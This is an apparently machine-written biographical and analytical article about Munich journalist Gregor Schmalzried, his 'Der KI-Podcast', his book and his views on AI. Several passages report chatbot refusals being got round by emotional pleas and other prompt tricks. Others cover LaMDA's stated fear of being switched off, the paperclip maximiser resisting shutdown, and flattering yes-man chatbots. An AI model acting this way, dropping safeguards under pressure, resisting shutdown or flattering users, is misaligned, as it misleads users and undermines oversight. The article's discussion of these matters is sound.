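# Gregor Schmalzried: career and public work of a German technology journalist

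## Education, early reporting, fiction podcasts and newsletter

Gregor Schmalzried is a German technology journalist who lives and works in Munich. He is best known as a host of "Der KI-Podcast", a weekly programme on artificial intelligence (KI in German) from ARD, the association of Germany's regional public broadcasters. Before he specialised in AI, he reported on technology more broadly, wrote and produced fiction podcasts, and ran a prize-winning newsletter. Most of the available information about those years comes from short biographies published by his publisher, booksellers and conferences. People usually write or approve such biographies themselves, so they are fairly reliable for job titles but less reliable for flattering claims.

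Bayerischer Rundfunk (BR), based in Munich, is Bavaria's public broadcaster and one of the nine regional broadcasters in ARD, which pool programmes for a national audience across Germany. Thomas Hinrichs, BR's director of information since 2014, created BR24 as a common label for all of BR's news, according to *Thomas Hinrichs*, a speaker profile from the media-industry congress Medientage. BR's editor-in-chief heads BR24, and ARD's AI podcast comes from his department, according to his Medientage profile, *Christian Nitsche*.

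BR24 and SWR, the public broadcaster of south-west Germany, provide the podcast on behalf of ARD, according to the Grimme-Institut (2024), a media institute that awards some of Germany's best-known prizes for television and online publishing. The labels in his biographies therefore vary without contradicting one another. *Gregor Schmalzried*, a contributor's page from Germany's cultural institute, the Goethe-Institut, links the podcast to ARD, while Lena Kronenbürger calls it BR's in *AI in newsrooms*, an interview with him for the same institute.

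Schmalzried is a freelancer (*freier Journalist*), not a permanent employee of any outlet. The Goethe-Institut and the author note in *Wir, aber besser* (2025), his book on AI, both describe him as a freelance journalist, and Medientage's *Gregor Schmalzried* gives his affiliation as "Selbstständig/ARD" (self-employed and ARD). German public broadcasters use many freelancers, some of whom present the same programme for years, so a listener would not notice that they aren't permanent staff. Freelancers can take other clients, however, and Schmalzried's book and newsletter are his own ventures, so they should not be read as BR's editorial position.

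### Studies and first years as a reporter

According to the author note in his book, published by Goldmann, Schmalzried was born in 1995 and studied English Studies and linguistics. The bookseller Hugendubel has the same sentence on its page for the audiobook, *Wir, aber besser* (2025). Neither text mentions a university, a journalism school, training in computer science or a *Volontariat*, the in-house traineeship through which many German journalists enter the profession.

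His interest in the subject began before his studies. In the introduction to the book, he calls the internet the second great obsession of his life, after dinosaurs. The obsession began on his parents' computer, over a slow ISDN line. He was drawn to the internet because he could always go deeper, which he couldn't do with a book or a television programme.

Schmalzried writes in the introduction that he has been a technology journalist since 2017, but the author note a few pages earlier gives 2018, "among others for Bayerischer Rundfunk". He may have published his first pieces in 2017 and started at BR the year after, since the note mentions BR in the same sentence as the later date. Neither statement names a first article, though, and the discrepancy could just as well be a mistake. He was in his early twenties on either date.

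The biographies list outlets but not articles, so the best guide to what he covered is his own recollection. He writes that in those years he kept running into technologies that people called revolutionary, and he names three: the blockchain (the shared ledger behind Bitcoin), quantum computing and the metaverse (a proposed successor to the internet built from virtual worlds). He found all three interesting and technically serious, but objected that each rested on a promise about the future. People buy Bitcoin because they believe it will be worth more one day, and people who work on quantum cryptography expect that somebody will eventually build a working quantum computer.

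In the book, the argument sets up a contrast with generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound on request. By his account, generative AI already worked before most people had heard of it. Because he published the book in 2025, the argument is good evidence of how he now sees his early beat, but not of what he told readers and listeners at the time.

Besides BR, Schmalzried has worked for Deutschlandfunk, the national public radio station, according to Hugendubel. An older biography from a conference on music and technology, Karajan Music Tech's *Gregor Schmalzried*, also lists the business magazine *brand eins*. It says he "writes and advises on tech and digital storytelling" and does not mention AI. The latest event it mentions is an award from 2022, so it probably dates from that year or soon after. 1E9's *Gregor Schmalzried*, an event organiser's profile from after the book's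 publication, introduces him as a consultant, speaker and journalist "covering generative AI". He had been a technology journalist for around five years before his biographies led with AI, and he was already doing advisory work by then.

### Fiction podcasts

The "digital storytelling" in the older biography included fiction. Schmalzried writes that he has made up stories since he was 14, some short and some long, often with supernatural and horror elements. He describes one of them in the book. It takes place in Blaurach, a village surrounded by rumours, where a pair of siblings hear an eerie voice at the edge of a lake. (This is the story he later gave to GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, to continue.)

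Karajan Music Tech credits Schmalzried as author and producer of two fiction podcasts: "Mia Insomnia", for the public broadcaster ARD, and "Flüsterwelt" ("Whisper World"), for Podstars by OMR, the podcast company of the Hamburg marketing and events firm OMR.

"Flüsterwelt" is the better documented of the two. OMR's *Neuer Podstars-Podcast*, an issue of the firm's podcast newsletter from late 2022, announced that the first three episodes had come out the day before. The series is conceived as a mystery podcast that never ends. In German usage, "mystery" means uncanny suspense more than detective work. Such stories normally hold their audience by promising an explanation, so a series without an ending has to do so in some other way. The issue includes an interview with Schmalzried about how an endless podcast works, what the script has to allow for, and how much depends on the pilot episode.

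The idea was his, and he had first described it to her about a year before the launch. She writes that she seldom thinks "wow, what a concept" about a new podcast, but did about this one. Her employer was producing the show, so her praise is weak evidence of its quality. The announcement is a reliable source for the premise and for whose idea it was, but it cannot show how the series later developed.

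The first episodes of "Flüsterwelt" came out at about the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022. Schmalzried was talking about the idea at roughly the time of his first experiments with GPT-3, which he places in the winter of 2021–22. Neither OMR's announcement nor the introduction to his book draws a connection between a story without an end and a machine that will continue any text.

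### The newsletter

Schmalzried's newsletter was titled with his own name in lower case. The entry *gregor schmalzried* in Reletter, a commercial newsletter directory, lists it on the publishing platform Substack with the tagline "AI, Media und die Zukunft" ("AI, media and the future"). All issues were free, and the directory lists 85.

The newsletter was presumably running by 2022. Reletter lists no starting date for it, but it won a Goldene Blogger award, according to Hugendubel, and Karajan Music Tech dates Schmalzried's award to that year.

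The newsletter's last known issues can be dated roughly from time stamps in the Reletter directory. Reletter lists an "emergency issue" on o1, a model that OpenAI released in September 2024, as six months old, which dates the snapshot to about March 2025. The newest issue listed, "Software für alle" ("Software for everyone"), was then two months old, so it appeared around January 2025. "Fake Magic" and "Die Zukunft war gestern" ("The future was yesterday") came out between the two. Reletter classes the newsletter as weekly, but four issues in about four months is closer to monthly, which suggests that Schmalzried had slowed down by the end of 2024.

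It is unclear whether he continued the newsletter after January 2025. The profiles from 1E9 and Medientage, both written after his book came out in November 2025, don't mention it, and Hugendubel mentions it only in connection with the prize. Without a later issue, it belongs among his past projects.

### Awards and nominations

His biographies list several honours, usually without saying what they were for. The table has what is known about each.

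| Honour | Year | Work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Top 30 bis 30" list, *medium magazin* | 2021 | No single work named | Karajan Music Tech |
| Goldene Blogger | 2022 | His newsletter | Karajan Music Tech for the year, Hugendubel for the work |
| RIAS Media Prize | Not stated | Not stated | Schmalzried (author note), 1E9 |
| Kurt Magnus Prize | Not stated | Not stated | Schmalzried (author note), 1E9 |
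| Deutscher Fernsehpreis, nomination | Not stated | Not stated | Schmalzried (author note), Hugendubel, 1E9 |
| Grimme Online Award, nomination | 2024 | "Der KI-Podcast" | Grimme-Institut |

Each year, the journalism trade magazine *medium magazin* lists 30 journalists aged 30 or under. The contents page of the issue, *Inhalt. 04/2021* (2021), doesn't name them but describes them as the most exciting talents in journalism, so the list recognises a person's promise more than a piece of work. The international broadcaster DW reported on the 2022 list, which included two of its own journalists. It wrote that the magazine was compiling the list for the 17th year running and tried to cover as diverse a cross-section of the industry as possible.

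The Goldene Blogger is a prize for people who publish online. At the gala where a professor won for his TikTok videos, viewers voted online and an academy of previous winners also voted (TU Dresden, 2023). If the rules were the same a year earlier, Schmalzried's newsletter had support from online voters, previous winners, or both.

RIAS Berlin's *RIAS Media Awards* describes the RIAS prize as an award for journalism that strengthens German-American understanding, open to radio, podcasts, television and digital media. Schmalzried's winning work therefore probably had an American angle, which would fit his reporting on an industry centred in California. The Kurt Magnus Prize is ARD's award for young radio talent. His nomination for the Deutscher Fernsehpreis, a television award, is a little puzzling because the work named in his biographies is nearly all audio or text. The biographies do not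 specify which programme the nomination was for or what he did on it.

The Grimme Online Award nomination is the only honour that the awarding body's own publication confirms in detail. In 2024 the Grimme-Institut gave a special prize for work on artificial intelligence, and "Der KI-Podcast" was one of three nominees. The institute's entry lists three hosts (Fritz Espenlaub, Marie Kilg and Schmalzried) and an editorial team of nine that includes them, though biographies tend to shorten this to a nomination for Schmalzried or for "his work".

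The prize went to another BR production, "In 5 Tagen Mord", in which a comedian and a technology journalist try to write a radio crime drama in five days with help from crime-fiction experts and ChatGPT. The journalist, Christian Schiffer, was also on the editorial team of "Der KI-Podcast". The jury called the two losing nominees outstanding and said they would also have deserved the award. It chose the crime drama because good informational programmes about AI already existed, while creative approaches were still rare.

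## How he came to specialise in AI, and his present roles

Schmalzried's interest in generative AI began with his fiction. In the introduction to his book, he dates his first contact with GPT-3 to the winter of 2021–22. GPT-3, made by the American company OpenAI, was a large language model (a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text). It had been out for more than a year, but using it required some technical skill, and hardly anyone outside specialist circles was interested.

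GPT-3 was a text-completion model with no chat window. It used patterns from its training text to calculate which words were likely to come next in a passage, added a word or part of a word, then repeated the calculation on the longer passage. Schmalzried gives the example of an unfinished sentence, "Germany's first female chancellor is called …", which the model would complete with a plausible ending such as "Merkel" or "Angela Merkel".

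### The Blaurach experiment

At first he was not impressed. GPT-3 made mistakes, repeated itself endlessly and sometimes answered complicated requests with pure gibberish. He was about to close the page when he wondered what it would do with one of his own stories. He gave it the first three paragraphs of a short story he had written years earlier, which revealed little beyond the setting, the rumour-ridden village of Blaurach.

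The model's continuation began with a warning to be careful outdoors, because Blaurach had an astonishing number of unexploded bombs. Nobody there could explain them, since no army had ever come near the place. Schmalzried had not mentioned bombs or any other danger, or asked for anything eerie. He writes that he immediately stopped caring about his own plot and wanted to know about the bombs.

He changed a few details and let the model continue. Then he repeatedly stopped it, wrote a little himself and handed the text back. When he next looked at the clock, hours had passed, and he could hardly tell his phrases from the model's. He compares the experience to contact with an alien life form.

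The eerie tone is easier to explain than he suggests. Many uncanny stories open in a village full of rumours, so a model that continues text in the most likely way would tend to keep the same mood. Unexploded bombs in a place that never saw a war are still a good idea, and they understandably appealed to a writer of horror stories. But he is describing one success with a system that, by his own account, often failed.

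Schmalzried recalled in 2025 that generative AI stood apart from blockchain and the other technologies he covered because it already worked, although the software still broke down into gibberish. The contrast is less clear for the companies behind it, which are also betting on the future when they spend heavily on training new models. Schmalzried puts that spending at hundreds of billions of euros in 2025 alone.

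When ChatGPT came out, he tested it in much the same playful way. In December 2022 he asked it to rank Germany's chancellors by attractiveness, and it put Willy Brandt first. It refused to do the same for the federal presidents, replying that nobody should judge politicians by their looks. After several more refusals he typed an exasperated plea in capital letters, and the chatbot produced a list with Christian Wulff at the top. He later learned that thousands of other users were finding at the same time that chatbots seemed to respond to emotional appeals. He admits that people seldom test a chatbot with sensible tasks, but he got to know the technology by trying things like this and being surprised by the results.

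By 2024 he was presenting a weekly programme on AI, but 1E9's festival profile for that year still listed his field as "digital technology". Profiles list it as generative AI only from 2025 onwards.

### "Der KI-Podcast"

*Der KI-Podcast*, which releases new episodes on Tuesdays, probably started in mid-2023. A podcast directory gives its episode count as 103, alongside chart positions from late July 2025. If the count is equally recent and the podcast came out every week, it would have started in mid-August 2023. But the directory lists no episodes between 18 June and 20 August 2024, and a summer break of that length would move the start back to around June.

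Schmalzried presents the show with Marie Kilg and Fritz Espenlaub, who both bring experience he lacks. Kilg was a product manager for Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, before moving into journalism. In May 2024, according to the show notes, she was a freelance journalist and an innovation manager at DW's Lab, and by August she had become DW's Chief AI Officer. She also writes about AI for people in the media, including a briefing on generative AI in journalism in which she and Körner point out that newsrooms have used rule-based software to write routine texts for around 15 years, so ChatGPT and similar tools continue a longer development.

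Espenlaub, an economist, worked in Paris for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that studies economic policy, before he trained as a journalist at BR, according to Medientage's *Fritz Espenlaub*. In 2025 he hosted the podcast series "The Peter Thiel Story", and the publisher Droemer has scheduled his book "Das Ende der Welt ist erst der Anfang" ("The end of the world is only the beginning") for 2026, according to his literary agency's profile, Marcel Hartges' *Fritz Espenlaub*.

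The three don't usually appear together. Of the ten episodes that the directory lists between 30 April and 27 August 2024, Schmalzried presented eight, usually with one of the other two and once with a guest, the technology podcaster Philipp Klöckner. Kilg and Espenlaub each took part in five. Espenlaub presented a live recording at TINCON, a festival for young people, with Christian Schiffer, an editor on the podcast who also runs BR24's internet desk.

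He has two further titles. The author note in Schmalzried describes him as the podcast's "Entwickler und Host". *Entwickler* can also mean a software developer, but here it means that he developed the programme. The word doesn't show how much of the idea was his and how much his colleagues'. A profile from Accelerate Tomorrow, a 2026 event, and a recent one from 1E9 call him "team lead". In 2024, 1E9's festival profile described him only as "one of the hosts", and that year's show notes list the whole team alphabetically, without ranks. He may have become team lead after that, or only begun to mention it then. Since he works freelance, the title presumably means that he runs the podcast's team, not that he has a staff post at BR.

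The line-up seems to have been stable. Schmalzried was still host and team lead according to the 2026 profile, and Espenlaub's agency lists him as co-host and also mentions his 2026 book. The most recent evidence for Kilg is the podcast's description in the directory, from about the summer of 2025, which names all three.

### How an episode works

In an interview with Kronenbürger, Schmalzried explained the programme's approach by arguing that anyone can now use AI to sound like an expert, so a polished product no longer shows that the person behind it knows anything. In his view, audiences need to see who is speaking, but don't necessarily need to hear that person's opinions. "We wanted people to recognise our voices and understand where we were coming from," he said of the podcast. He expects journalism with a recognisable person behind it to become more important, while AI takes over useful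 but anonymous articles, such as advice on treating sunburn or answers to "How does this work?"

"Wie funktioniert KI eigentlich?" ("How does AI actually work?"), the episode of 28 May 2024, asks a question of just that anonymous kind. Schmalzried and Espenlaub start from a puzzle. Language models only ever add the next word to a sentence, on the basis of statistical probability, yet the result is a machine that often seems to understand the world much as people do. They take the explanation from the name GPT, which stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", and go through it term by term:

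- **Generative** (about four and a half minutes) covers how a model arrives at its next word.
- **Pre-trained** (ten and a half minutes) covers how its developers train it before anyone uses it.
- **Transformer** (six and a half minutes) covers what happens inside the model. A transformer is a type of neural network that weighs the words of a passage against one another to work out what each means in context.

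Training gets the most time, which makes sense for an audience of beginners, because it mostly explains how a program that guesses the next word came to guess so well. The show notes link to an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an illustrated guide by the *Financial Times* and a more technical set of diagrams of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model.

The last seven and a half minutes or so go to a regular feature, "Was haben wir diese Woche mit KI gemacht?" ("What did we do with AI this week?"), in which the hosts discuss their own experiments. All ten episodes from that period list it except the live recording. Metacast's *Lösen wir mit KI die Klimakrise?* also places it after the conclusion of an episode on AI and climate change. The feature suits Schmalzried's aim of making the hosts recognisable, because a chatbot that can explain a transformer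 still cannot report what a host such as Marie Kilg did that week. It also resembles the way he came to the subject himself.

Most episodes last 28 to 42 minutes and have a single question as their title. Some respond to the news. Schmalzried and Klöckner discussed Apple's plans for AI on the iPhone the day after the company presented them in June 2024. Others are more playful. Before Germany's match against Hungary at that summer's European football championship, Schmalzried and Espenlaub had several AI systems compete to predict the result, to explore whether algorithms can see the future. In an episode on how users trick chatbots into breaking their rules, Kilg described getting one to promise her 3,000 protein bars. The programme has also covered model collapse (the decline in quality that can occur when developers train new models on text from older ones), political bias in chatbots,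 self-driving cars and, in May 2024, the fear that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity.

### How large is the audience?

The boldest claims about the podcast's success come from people with something to promote. The speaker profile from 1E9 describes it as "currently the number 1 German-language podcast on artificial intelligence". Espenlaub was also working for that organisation as a journalist and presenter in 2024. Hugendubel's pre-order page for the audiobook of Schmalzried's book gives a subtitle that describes the podcast as Germany's most successful on AI, while the subtitle on the page of another retailer, jpc, has only "the successful AI podcast". A second profile from Accelerate Tomorrow has the more modest "one of the leading AI podcasts in the German-speaking market". None of these descriptions includes a figure or a date.

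*Der KI-Podcast* charted well for a programme on one technical subject, though the available chart positions cover only five days. According to its directory entry, between 25 and 29 July 2025 it ranked between third and sixth among science podcasts in Germany on Apple Podcasts, and between 56th and 73rd among all podcasts. On Spotify it ranked eighth or ninth in science.

The evidence supports calling the podcast one of the leading German podcasts on AI, but the chart rankings do not show that it is number one. A science chart compares it with programmes about medicine or space, while a rival AI podcast may be listed under technology. Its rivals include "KI verstehen" ("Understanding AI") from Deutschlandfunk, which the podcast's own show notes have linked to. The rankings also do not show how many people listen.

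Schmalzried's work on AI has also earned him recognition in a field he did not train in. The trade magazine *medium magazin*, which had put him on its list of young talents in 2021, included him among its science journalists of the year for 2024. He came second, according to 1E9, but its wording ("among the #2") is garbled and could mean a shared place. The author note in his book mentions the honour without a rank.

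### Teaching, speaking and advising

Schmalzried teaches generative AI at Hochschule Landshut, a university of applied sciences north-east of Munich. He is a *Lehrbeauftragter*, the German term for an outside lecturer hired to teach particular courses. His English profiles usually translate this as "lecturer", which can make the post sound more permanent than it is. He was already teaching somewhere by 27 August 2024, when he is listed in the podcast's show notes as a "Dozent" (lecturer), with no institution named.

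He also wrote a monthly column for *brand eins* about the uses and consequences of AI in work and society, according to 1E9's 2024 festival profile. His more recent profiles don't mention the column, so he may have stopped writing it. They present him as a speaker, and the events that list him include a media-industry congress and a conference on music and technology.

His other main occupation is consulting. According to Medientage, he advises companies on generative AI strategy and implementation. His 2024 profile at 1E9 began "journalist, speaker and consultant", while the later one begins "consultant, speaker and journalist". Speaker profiles are partly advertisements, so the new order may reflect what event organisers want to book more than how he spends his time.

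Schmalzried reports on AI for a public broadcaster and openly advises companies on it at the same time. The show notes for six episodes of *Der KI-Podcast* between 30 April and 20 August 2024 described him as "freier Tech-Journalist und Berater" (freelance technology journalist and consultant), though a week later "lecturer" had replaced "consultant". Neither those notes nor his later profiles name any clients or mention a conflict between the two jobs.

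## What he tells audiences about AI and its risks

Schmalzried sets out his views on AI most fully in his first book, *Wir, aber besser* ("Us, but better"), a paperback of about 250 pages for general readers, published on 19 November 2025. He writes in the introduction that the book is more about people than technology. He leaves out detailed instructions and software recommendations because they would go out of date at once. Each of the seven chapters covers one way he thinks AI can help people advance.

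| Chapter | Pages | Some of its sections |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 21–74 | "The probability machine", "Hallucinations", "Superintelligence" |
| Productivity | 75–118 | "How do I avoid being replaced?", "AGI" |
| Imagination | 119–158 | "The last writer's block", "Planet Fake" |
| Access | 159–178 | "Talking computers", "AI for everyone" |
| Growth | 179–202 | "Electricity", "AI for corporations", "AI for continents" |
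| Control | 203–216 | "Life and death of the prompt engineer", "The great disappearance" |
| Humanity | 217–230 | "Turing's test", "Silence", "Leaps" |

Of the seven chapters in Schmalzried's book, those on intelligence and productivity take up nearly half the pages, while the one on control takes up 14 pages. The sections on AGI (artificial general intelligence, which matches or exceeds people in almost all intellectual tasks) and superintelligence (AI that far exceeds them) total about 13 pages and appear in the intelligence and productivity chapters. If his main worry were that people might lose control of AI, he would probably have put these sections in the control chapter. Page counts are a crude measure, but they fit the book's optimistic subtitle about seven ideas for how AI can make people more creative and more human.

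### The case for using AI

The introduction begins with the launch of ChatGPT. OpenAI built it in two weeks around GPT-3.5, a model that most of its staff already considered outdated. Greg Brockman, one of the company's founders, expected at most a Twitter thread with 5,000 likes. A million people tried the chatbot within five days, and 100 million within two months. Schmalzried says OpenAI misjudged the launch because its engineers knew their technology thoroughly but had overlooked the people who would use it. He says the AI revolution began when teachers, teenagers and creative people started experimenting with the tool.

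He then turns to Germany, where he thinks AI's main effect on everyday life so far has been worry. Teachers worry that pupils will let a chatbot do their homework, and employees worry that they will lose their jobs. Socially engaged people fear that the big technology companies will become even more powerful, and managers fear that their firms will fall behind. He writes that none of these worries is entirely unjustified.

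Schmalzried compares fears about AI with earlier German reactions to new technology. When Google and Wikipedia grew large, Germans feared for young people's critical thinking. With Street View and Facebook they feared the end of privacy, and with TikTok they feared Chinese propaganda and opaque algorithms. He writes that there was a great deal of fear and a little regulation, and asks how much good it did. The technology companies are now the most powerful in the world, about half of European teenagers describe themselves as addicted to social media, and populist parties do better on TikTok than anywhere else online. He concludes that people should consider that AI might be a good thing, form a picture of the future they want and help to build it. In his view, the biggest mistake would be to do nothing and let others decide how AI develops.

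The last step does not follow from the history. If Europe regulated only a little and the harm came anyway, it could just as well have needed more or earlier regulation. He also does not show what would have happened with no rules at all. And Europeans did use these products widely. As he points out himself, TikTok became the most important app for many young people within a few years. Their use helped make the company powerful but gave them very little say in how the app worked.

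Schmalzried could reply that he wants people to shape AI as well as use it. His best example is from the summer of 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and switched off GPT-4o, until then its main model. Thousands of users protested within hours, and after a day the company brought the old model back as an option. This shows that customers can change a company's decision, but they only got back a product they liked. A worker who fears losing a job, or a citizen who thinks OpenAI has too much power, cannot solve that problem by choosing a different model.

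Schmalzried writes that building a good future with AI is "not only" a task for chief executives and politicians, which leaves a role for both alongside users. The most sensible reading is that he wants personal experimentation as well as regulation. The introduction raises the question of how to assign responsibility for a new mass medium but proposes no law.

The Bund Deutscher Kriminalbeamter (BDK), a professional association of German detectives, reviewed Schmalzried's book in January 2026 and recommended it without reservation. The reviewer reads it as an argument for using AI to amplify thought, never to replace it, and highlights two of the book's warnings. People accept AI results unchecked more readily as the results improve, and nobody should treat AI agents (programs that carry out tasks largely on their own) like persons. The reviewer also recommends the book on professional grounds,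 because criminals already use deepfakes and imitated voices, and detectives who ignore AI will not understand the new methods.

The review is short and contains no criticism. It assesses the book's usefulness for police work but not its argument about earlier technology companies. Published criticism of the book is hard to find, so it is unclear what AI specialists think of it.

### Why chatbots seem human

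The first chapter opens with the exasperated plea in capital letters that got ChatGPT to rank Germany's presidents by their looks. Other users were collecting similar tricks, such as threatening the chatbot, encouraging it like a sports coach or offering it money. One programmer found that promising a tip of 20 dollars made its answers slightly longer and promising 100 dollars made them much longer, with the effect levelling off at about 200 dollars. Schmalzried calls her test not very scientific, but he also reports that researchers at Microsoft improved a model's results by more than ten per cent with phrases such as "this is very important for my career", and that a team at Google got better answers in mathematics by telling a chatbot to take a deep breath first. He adds that most of these tricks have stopped working, although capitals and exclamation marks still make a model less likely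 to miss an important instruction.

Language models calculate probabilities, yet they respond to pleading. Schmalzried attributes this to their training data, which includes novels, screenplays, articles and a large part of the internet. Some of this text comes from forums where upset people ask for help, and from scripts in which couples argue until one of them gives in. The model learns these patterns along with the facts. During post-training, a later stage, human testers, many of them in the global South, train it to give answers that are as helpful and human as possible. He compares the result to a mirror that reflects whatever people put in front of it.

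His main example is Blake Lemoine, a Google employee who began testing LaMDA, an experimental internal chatbot, in autumn 2021. When Lemoine asked what it was afraid of, LaMDA replied that it was very afraid of being switched off and that this would be exactly like death. Lemoine came to believe that the system was conscious. He sent a group email asking whether LaMDA had feelings, and he considered hiring a lawyer to represent its rights. Nobody at Google took him seriously, so in June 2022 he published the conversations and spoke to the press. Google called his claims completely baseless and fired him.

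Schmalzried thinks Lemoine was almost certainly wrong. He writes that LaMDA was very primitive by today's standards and that there is no solid evidence that a language model like LaMDA or GPT-4 can have feelings or consciousness. But he suggests that Lemoine may have been a pioneer, as one of the first people to believe they had found a chatbot with feelings. Many others have since come close to that belief. He cites a survey of ChatGPT users from less than two years later, in the journal *Neuroscience of Consciousness*. Only one in three ruled out that the chatbot had anything like conscious experience, and one in four thought it likely that its feelings resembled a human's.

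The second of his two reasons is the better one, because the first, that LaMDA lacked feelings because it was primitive, gets weaker with every more capable model. The comparison with a mirror is a good reason to discount what LaMDA said about itself, since a system trained on human writing would probably produce such sentences whether or not it felt anything. That also means the sentences can't show that it felt nothing.

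The way Lemoine questioned LaMDA further weakens his evidence. He told it that he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was conscious, and asked whether that was true. LaMDA agreed and said it was a person. Schmalzried rightly calls this a leading question, because "yes" is the most natural way to continue such a conversation.

He then argues more specifically that LaMDA was echoing fictional robots. In the film *Her*, the AI Samantha says she wants to learn everything about everything, and LaMDA told Lemoine that it wished to learn more about the world. In *I, Robot*, the robot Sonny thinks it would be better not to die. Schmalzried traces the theme to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, the first story to use the word "robot", from the Czech *robota* (forced labour). Čapek's robots develop feelings and overthrow their human masters. Schmalzried writes that today's models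 have all these stories in their training data, and that people told them about the Terminator for so long that they believed they were it.

This is plausible, but two similar pairs of quotations are weak evidence. The lines share a theme but hardly any wording. People also write about the fear of death in many kinds of text, so a model could have learned to talk about it without robot stories. Testing this would require training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes stories about dangerous AI, then comparing their behavior. The comparison would have to be repeated after post-training, which might well remove any difference. It would also have to cover what the models do as well as what they say, because harmful actions are a much bigger problem than menacing talk.

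### Superintelligence and the alignment episode

Schmalzried had addressed the fear of a hostile machine more directly a year and a half before the book. On 14 May 2024 he and Marie Kilg presented an episode of *Der KI-Podcast* called "AI Alignment: Könnte eine KI uns alle umbringen?" ("Could an AI kill us all?"). Its four main parts cover the paperclip maximiser, the meaning of alignment, the origins of the fear of a super-AI, and whether the danger is real or *Spinnerei* (crackpot ideas).

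The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. It imagines an extremely capable AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI would try to acquire more metal and energy to make more paperclips, and it would resist being switched off because it could then make no more. If it were capable enough to succeed, it would eventually use up everything within reach, including what people need to live. It would not have to hate anyone or be conscious to do this. Its makers wanted a useful factory machine, but the goal they gave it only roughly described what they wanted. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

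Schmalzried's explanation of LaMDA doesn't answer the paperclip maximiser argument. He thinks LaMDA sounded like a frightened robot because it had learned from stories about frightened robots. The paperclip maximiser is dangerous because of its goal, and would be just as dangerous if nobody had ever written a story about robots. Schmalzried writes that the trail leads back to ourselves and not to some alien superintelligence. He may be right about unsettling conversations with chatbots, but people who worry about alignment mostly worry about an AI's goals.

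The links in the episode's programme notes are mostly about the history of the fear. They cover Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, old stories and anxieties, Stephen Hawking's 2014 warning about the dangers of a super-AI, and effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and includes some members who regard AI as a threat to human survival. None leads to technical research on alignment. The links are weak evidence of what the hosts said, and the notes do not answer the question in the title. It is unclear whether Schmalzried concluded that the danger was real or *Spinnerei*.

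He is also cautious about AGI in his book. In the introduction, he reports that some experts, such as the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, think rapid progress could lead to AGI within a few years, but he doesn't say whether he agrees. He argues that AI would have changed the world permanently even if it never advanced past its 2025 level. Hinton is also one of the best-known people to warn that AI could escape human control, but Schmalzried cites him in the introduction only on the speed of progress.

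A book about everyday use can reasonably leave the date of AGI open, because the advice to experiment with AI is much the same either way. The danger is harder to set aside. If there were a serious chance of a system like the paperclip maximiser, telling people to take the wheel would not be enough, because ordinary users cannot correct the goals of a superintelligence. The companies that build such systems and the governments that oversee them would have to do that.

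Other episodes he presented in 2024 dealt with more immediate problems. A week after the alignment episode, he and Kilg discussed how clichés get into AI systems and how developers influence the systems' political leanings. In August they discussed model collapse, which the programme notes describe as one of the greatest threats to the internet and the AI world. It is unclear whether his view of the extreme risks has changed since, because there is no clear record of his view in 2024 to compare with later statements.

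### Chatbots that agree with everything

In the first chapter of his book, Schmalzried writes that chatbots are most dangerous when they agree with everything a user says, and less so when they criticise or fight people. He calls language models notorious yes-men and compares them to a personal echo chamber that can confirm even a person's deepest and most harmful thoughts. People trust the chatbot because it sounds like them. In the worst case, he warns, such agreement can isolate people in their own view and cut them off from reality.

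His account of training may explain why this happens, although he doesn't make the connection here. Testers teach a model to give answers that people find helpful, and people often like being told that they are right, so the model may learn to flatter its users. Ordinary people can encounter this danger with existing chatbots, whereas the paperclip maximiser would require superintelligence.

However, he cites no case or study to support the warning, and "most dangerous" is a strong claim. He compares agreeable chatbots with hostile ones, but not with other dangers, such as criminals who use AI for fraud. The warning also complicates his advice in the introduction. If users shape AI through what they prefer and complain about, and many of them prefer a chatbot that takes their side, they will push companies towards the quality he fears. Some of the shaping would therefore have to come from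 people willing to disappoint users.

The same fault annoys him at work. He told Kronenbürger in *Between a tool and a turning point* that AI often accepts everything as good. He would like a system that can tell good ideas from bad ones and does not blindly support whatever he suggests.

### AI in newsrooms

That interview, which is about journalism, probably dates from late 2025 or after, since Schmalzried says ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users and his book gives half a billion for the middle of that year. He compares working without AI to using a computer with a broken touchpad, which is possible but slow and tedious. Earlier tools, such as transcription software, did one job each, and a few specialists looked after them. Now everyone in a newsroom has access to AI, including colleagues who were never interested in it.

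He told Kronenbürger that few people refuse to use AI and that ignorance is the more common obstacle. A colleague had photographed a printed text, and somebody else was about to type it out by hand, not knowing that a chatbot could read the picture. In his experience, age is a poor guide to how well people adapt. He knows many younger editors who are surprisingly far behind, perhaps because they have a very traditional idea of the job, while people who always tinkered with databases and routines adapt more easily. Established media organisations struggle to fit the new tools into old processes, and young production companies have an advantage because they build their work around AI from the start.

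His most contentious view concerns writing. He says AI can now produce text good enough for standard news articles if it is given a structure, ideas and the right instructions, though he excludes columns and special formats. When Kronenbürger asked whether writing sentence by sentence would soon be obsolete, Schmalzried said it was "perfectly fine" if journalists in future don't master it and instead instruct an AI and edit its output. He says AI cannot replace a journalist's judgement about which topics are worth pursuing and what makes a difference to people.

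These two positions are in tension. Finding the weak sentence or the missing fact in a fluent draft takes judgement about prose, and journalists have traditionally acquired much of that judgement by writing badly and being corrected. Those who skip this stage may edit less well. The BDK's reviewer pointed to a warning in Schmalzried's own book that people check AI's work less carefully as it gets better. Schmalzried may be right that experienced journalists lose little by letting AI write a first draft, but it is less clear how beginners would become experienced, and the interview does not cover this.

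His model for trust is the podcast, with its recognisable hosts. He thinks text is the hardest case because it has no voice, though a writer's personality can still come through in their word choice or the way they do research. A recognisable author or host is a good defence against anonymous AI articles and people who use AI to pose as experts, but not against the deepfakes and realistic artificial voices Kronenbürger had asked about. A host with hundreds of hours of published recordings is easier to imitate than a stranger, and listeners who trust the voice are more likely to believe the fake. They would need a way to check that a recording came from the broadcaster.
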